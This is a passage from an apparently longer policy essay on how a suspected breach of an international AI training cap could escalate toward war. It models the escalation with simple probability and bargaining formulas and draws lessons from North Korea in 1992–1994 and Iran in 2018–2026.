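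On day 60 of State B's 145-day run, State A's analysts notice that a warehouse has bought far more cooling equipment than it needs. From this one anomaly, they estimate a 32 per cent chance of cheating, as in the earlier calculation. State B doesn't know how much State A has seen. State A is under pressure to act quickly, because a real run would finish in 85 days. Both sides can still avoid escalation if State B explains the purchase with records that State A can check.

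State A asks to inspect the warehouse, and State B refuses or shows the inspectors only part of it. State A takes this as a sign of guilt, but State B might refuse because the building holds its codebreaking computers. If a guilty State B would refuse 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 30 per cent, a refusal raises the chance that State B is cheating from 32 to 59 per cent. State B suspects that the request is a pretext for spying. Inspectors from a third country might satisfy both states by counting the AI chips in the building and reporting nothing else.

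If that fails, State A suspends the training cap to protect itself in case State B already has a lead. State B believes that State A used an unproven accusation as an excuse to race. Officials in both capitals who always expected the agreement to fail now seem to have been right, which makes compromise harder to defend. State A can keep a return to the agreement possible by continuing inspections and setting a date to reinstate the cap.

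State B now fears an attack, so it moves chips underground, spreads them among more buildings and copies its model's weights. It considers this self-defence. State A's generals see that a strike is less likely to succeed with each passing week, and argue that they must strike now or lose the chance. State B could weaken that argument by reporting each new site, but this would give State A a list of targets unless State A had promised not to strike reported sites.

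State A may try covert sabotage, hoping to gain time without a confrontation. State B can't tell which of its equipment failures are accidents, so it may retaliate for some that State A did not cause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised it. But secrecy also lets either leader back down without public humiliation.

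If the run continues, State A may decide that only an open attack will stop it. Suppose State A's missiles destroy the warehouse and kill 30 technicians. State A thinks the matter is closed, but State B can't hide the deaths and fears that if it does nothing, State A will attack the declared sites next. The fighting might stop if State A announces that it has finished and State B can find a response that its public will notice but that kills few people.

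Otherwise State B threatens things that State A values more than a warehouse, such as its power grid, its satellites or its supply of chips from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. State B hopes its threats will make State A cautious, but State A believes giving in would invite blackmail. Some satellites carry ordinary military messages and also serve nuclear forces, so an attack on one could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. An agreed list of forbidden targets would help, but the two sides would have to write it before the crisis.

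State B fears for its nuclear deterrent, so it sends submarines to sea and moves mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. State A mistakes this for preparation for a launch and raises its own alert. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. That crisis ended because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

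Most disputes would stop well before a nuclear alert. If each of the seven moves from one stage to the next had an illustrative 50 per cent chance, fewer than one anomaly in a hundred would end in a nuclear alert. At 80 per cent, about one in five would. Halving the chance of any single move halves the overall chance of an alert, so an easy measure at the start can reduce the risk as much as a drastic one at the end.

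### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting would. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they might still fight. States have reason to bluff about their strength and resolve, which makes a bargain hard to find, and they may be unable to commit to keeping one. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), OscarD applies both explanations to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

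Suppose that State A and State B are dividing benefits worth 100. If they fought today, State A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning everything. Once State B has its new model, State A's chance falls to 10 per cent. War costs each side 10, so State A expects

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

from fighting now. After the shift, State B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war. It would then refuse any division that gave it less than 80, leaving State A with at most 20.

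State B might promise today that State A will always receive 55. Both would prefer this to an immediate war, in which State B expects only 30. But once State B is strong enough to insist on 80, nothing makes it keep its word. State A therefore prefers to fight now if

(p₁ − p₂)V > c_A + c_B,

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning before and after the shift, V is the value of what they are dividing, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side. Here 50 is greater than 20, so State A attacks.

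If nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on each state, the right-hand side is 200 and no shift in power is large enough to justify war. But this conclusion depends on both states still being able to retaliate after the shift. If State A expects to lose that ability and then its independence, it may see even a ruinous war today as the smaller loss.

OscarD's post points out that other countries would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and leave them alone. The superintelligence itself is therefore not what makes the situation unacceptable.

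Inspections reduce bluffing, but they solve the commitment problem only if the project stops as a result. State A might see exactly what State B is building and attack because of it.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple formula can express State A's decision in the running case. Attacking looks better than doing nothing if

s × p × D > C.

Here p is the chance that State B is about to gain a decisive advantage, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent it. D is the harm to State A if State B succeeds, and C is the expected harm to State A from attacking, including any retaliation.

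After one alarm, there is a 32 per cent chance that the violation is real. If a real violation has a 25 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage, then

p = 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08.

With s at 0.5 and D at 100, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.08 × 100 = 4. State A should attack only if it expects the harm from attacking, C, to be less than 4 on the same scale. If it considers nuclear war as bad as State B's dominance, so that both score 100, a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war is enough to rule out the attack. If the chance were one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's estimate, C would be at least 33.

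If a second, independent inspection also raises an alarm, the chance of a real violation rises to 81 per cent and the threshold for C rises from 4 to about 10. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the threshold to about 0.6. A government that expected C to be 8 would hold back after one alarm but might attack after two.

Inspection can be worth waiting for even if State A already favours an attack. Suppose C is 2. Attacking at once has an expected net benefit of 4 − 2 = 2. The second check has about a 36 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and State A would attack only if it did. Waiting is then worth about

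0.36 × (10 − 2) ≈ 2.9,

and State A avoids attacking in the other 64 per cent of cases. But this assumes that an attack will work as well after the inspection as before. If State B uses the delay to disperse its chips, and s falls below about 0.38, State A does better by attacking at once. Hardening in the middle of a crisis is dangerous for this reason. State A can afford to wait for evidence only if State B is not using the time to put the project out of reach.

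The formula counts an attack as either preventing the advantage or failing, although past sabotage mostly bought time. It compares attacking only with doing nothing, and ignores milder responses, such as an agreed correction, that might work with much smaller losses. It also treats State B as passive, but State B may do the same calculation, expect an attack, and hide its chips earlier or strike first. D is the least well-supported number, because nobody has seen a state gain a decisive advantage from AI. With the same evidence, a leader who set D at 1,000 instead of 100 would accept ten times the losses from an attack.

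### How likely researchers think a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AGI might lead to war. They found that the probability was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

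Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to D, s and C. The formula omits the fourth and assumes that State B would use its advantage against State A. According to the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), which quotes the RAND work, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first state to adopt AGI keeps its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states will feel they have time to catch up.

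The finding about monopolies suggests that a state that cheats on an AI agreement might also attack first. If State B finished its training run and found that the model was as powerful as it had hoped, it would have better evidence of what AGI could do than State A ever had. It might then strike State A's data centres to keep State A from catching up.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the leaders who take warnings about powerful AI most seriously may also be the most willing to go to war, which is awkward for the people who give governments those warnings. Rendall and colleagues write that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI. Losing control is one of the three dangers in their "triple risk", along with being overtaken and starting a war, and they think it could be far worse than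 the other two.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt a preventive war would happen. A state might be unable to eliminate its rival's programme, and it's hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. They think the risk would rise if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could bring one about.

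An agreement would weaken one of these restraints, because a large training run that would otherwise be routine can become a violation and perhaps a justification for force. Negotiators could reduce this danger by listing the permitted responses to a violation and leaving armed attack off the list.

Other analysts doubt that an attack would achieve enough to be worth launching. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A contribution to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that AGI will face the same obstacles that already make it hard for one great power to defeat another decisively. These are good reasons to keep the estimated probability of preventive war low, but leaders would act on their own beliefs about AGI, which could change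 quickly after a few alarming demonstrations.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. Nobody outside the country knew how much it had. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

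The IAEA wanted to examine two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, to help it work out the true amount. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, relying partly on American satellite photographs. The next month North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

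In May 1994 North Korea began unloading its reactor's fuel, about 8,000 rods containing enough plutonium for several more bombs. It would not let inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how the reactor had run in earlier years. The United States sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. A North Korean negotiator had already threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire".

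The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the Yongbyon reactor. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months. On 16 June President Clinton was meeting his advisers to decide whether to send reinforcements, which North Korea might have seen as preparation for an attack. During the meeting, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to report that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay.

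Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and the plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium, the issue that had started the crisis, until much of the work on the new reactors was complete.

The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The deal arguably rewarded a violator and let it keep its secrets, but the freeze stopped the programme at its most productive point, and the alternative in 1994 was probably a large war over an uncertain amount of plutonium, perhaps a few kilograms.

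### Iran, 2018 to 2026

When the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept its nuclear limits. Washington restored its sanctions, and a year later Iran began exceeding the limits in stages. Iran also reduced the inspectors' access when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. Each side could say it was responding to the other, while the inspectors gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

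In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work at three sites, mostly before 2004. On 12 June the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. On 22 June American bombers struck Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan with cruise missiles. A ceasefire began two days later. By then the war had killed around 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

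The IAEA finding probably did not cause the attack. Prime Minister Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Three months before the attack, American intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was not building a bomb. In the formula, p had not clearly risen, but C had fallen because in 2024 Israel had crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. North Korea could still devastate Seoul in 1994, so an attack there would have led to far greater losses.

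Iran blamed the IAEA for preparing the way for the attacks. In early July it suspended cooperation, and the agency's inspectors left the country. They later visited some undamaged facilities but not the bombed enrichment plants. In September the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections.

That arrangement soon collapsed because of a penalty written into the 2015 deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that when a party reported serious non-compliance, a countdown began, after which UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August, and the sanctions returned in late September. The penalty had worked as designed, but Iran then repudiated the inspection arrangement, and inspectors lost access when they badly needed it.

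On 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. A ceasefire in April halted most of the fighting.

By the time this second war began, the IAEA had gone more than eight months without verifying Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency put the last known amount at about 440 kilograms, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Bombing had destroyed centrifuges but left other governments less sure of where the uranium was. State A would have the same problem after an attack, because State B would probably expel the inspectors monitoring its million declared chips. State A would then have worse evidence for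 deciding on a second attack than it had for the first.

The 1994 case is more relevant to a contest between great powers, because a state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would face harm closer to what was expected then, or much worse. But both attacks on Iran came during negotiations, and other governments may remember this when a rival offers to talk instead of striking.

### What could slow the escalation

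A hotline lets a leader say that an incident was an accident or that an attack is over. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to could carry such messages, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could agree in advance who must answer and how quickly, and test the line every week.

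A limited, announced response can let a state retaliate without starting another round of attacks. On 23 June 2025 Iran gave advance notice before firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died, and a ceasefire came the next day. Such a response is still dangerous. In January 2020 Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. None of the troops were killed, but more than 100 suffered brain injuries. Hours later, Iranian air defences mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

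The remote data centres that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend would reduce the pressure to retaliate after an attack, but they would also lower C, which makes attacking more tempting. The RAND work that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend that the United States develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which would reduce the harm, D, if that adversary took the lead. Governments should do this work when tensions are low and declare the new sites, because the same construction during a crisis could provoke an attack.

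Sharing the benefits of AI gives a weaker state something to lose by attacking. The commitment problem applies here too, because the leader could stop sharing once it no longer feared the weaker state. North Korea had reason to doubt such promises, because builders poured the first concrete for its new reactors only in August 2002, even though the Agreed Framework had aimed to complete the project by 2003. The leader would reassure the weaker state more by handing over something useful at the start, such as chips on that state's own territory.

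States can also share safety research at little risk, since none wants a rival to lose control of a powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two obstacles to a believable promise not to misuse a decisive advantage. The first, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government that sincerely intends restraint may change its mind or lose office.

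Because of these obstacles, most familiar ways of showing good faith don't work. An expensive friendly gesture reveals little, because an aggressive government would also gladly pay for one to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise restrains such a government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination, and the damage to its reputation probably wouldn't be that large a loss.

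Some of the paper's proposals are meant to increase the penalty for breaking a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad, as in the third-country siting that Scher and colleagues mention, use them remotely and forfeit them if it broke its promise. More speculatively, it could build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable some of its own assets after a first strike. Rivals would have to trust the sensors used to determine whether an attack had happened, and be sure that the United States had no other weapons. They would also need to know that it had no secret AI systems without these limits, which would again require searching for hidden data centres.

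More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Greater congressional control would have to overcome presidents' long habit of acting alone. The Trump administration, for example, maintained that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran.

Partial reassurance can still be useful. The earlier calculation assumed that State B would certainly use a decisive advantage against State A. If State A thought the chance was only 50 per cent, the threshold for C would fall from 4 to 2, and at 10 per cent it would be 0.4. The paper accepts that no available measure would reassure a rival that was sure of both the coming advantage and the hostile intent. Its case for restraint is strongest if rivals are uncertain about both, as they probably are.

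### From a standoff back to an agreement

Rivals already threatening one another's AI projects could begin by promising not to attack certain sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists of the facilities every January since 1992, despite several military crises. Neither inspects the other's sites, so the lists may be incomplete. Even an incomplete list of State B's data centres would help State A, which could compare the list with its own intelligence and ask about any differences.

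Next, the two states could try network taps and visits at a few of the listed sites. After that, they might pause their largest training runs for 90 days, and renew the pause only if both were satisfied with the checks. A short pause limits what either could lose if the other cheated. Because of the commitment problem, a state is tempted to fight when a single step would shift power by more than the two sides together would lose in a war. Many small steps are therefore safer than one large one, provided that each side can stop if the other does.

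State B would also need a way to admit to its hidden chips without being punished, or it will keep them hidden. The two sides could allow several months in which either could register undeclared chips without penalty. This would reward past cheating to some extent, as the Agreed Framework did, but it would give State A a more accurate register and leave fewer buildings unexplained. Once the register and the trial inspections had proved reliable for about a year, negotiators could add a lasting training cap and challenge inspections.

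A frightening crisis can make governments more willing to negotiate. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on the hotline and signed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Neither had bombed the other's territory. After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, by contrast, even a limited inspection arrangement between Iran and the IAEA lasted less than three months. State A and State B would probably find it much easier to restore their agreement before the first open attack.

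States could enter an agreement without dismissing their hackers and spies. Inspectors could not confirm that a state had given up its ability to sabotage a data centre, so each state would keep that ability in reserve while it learned how far it could rely on the inspections.
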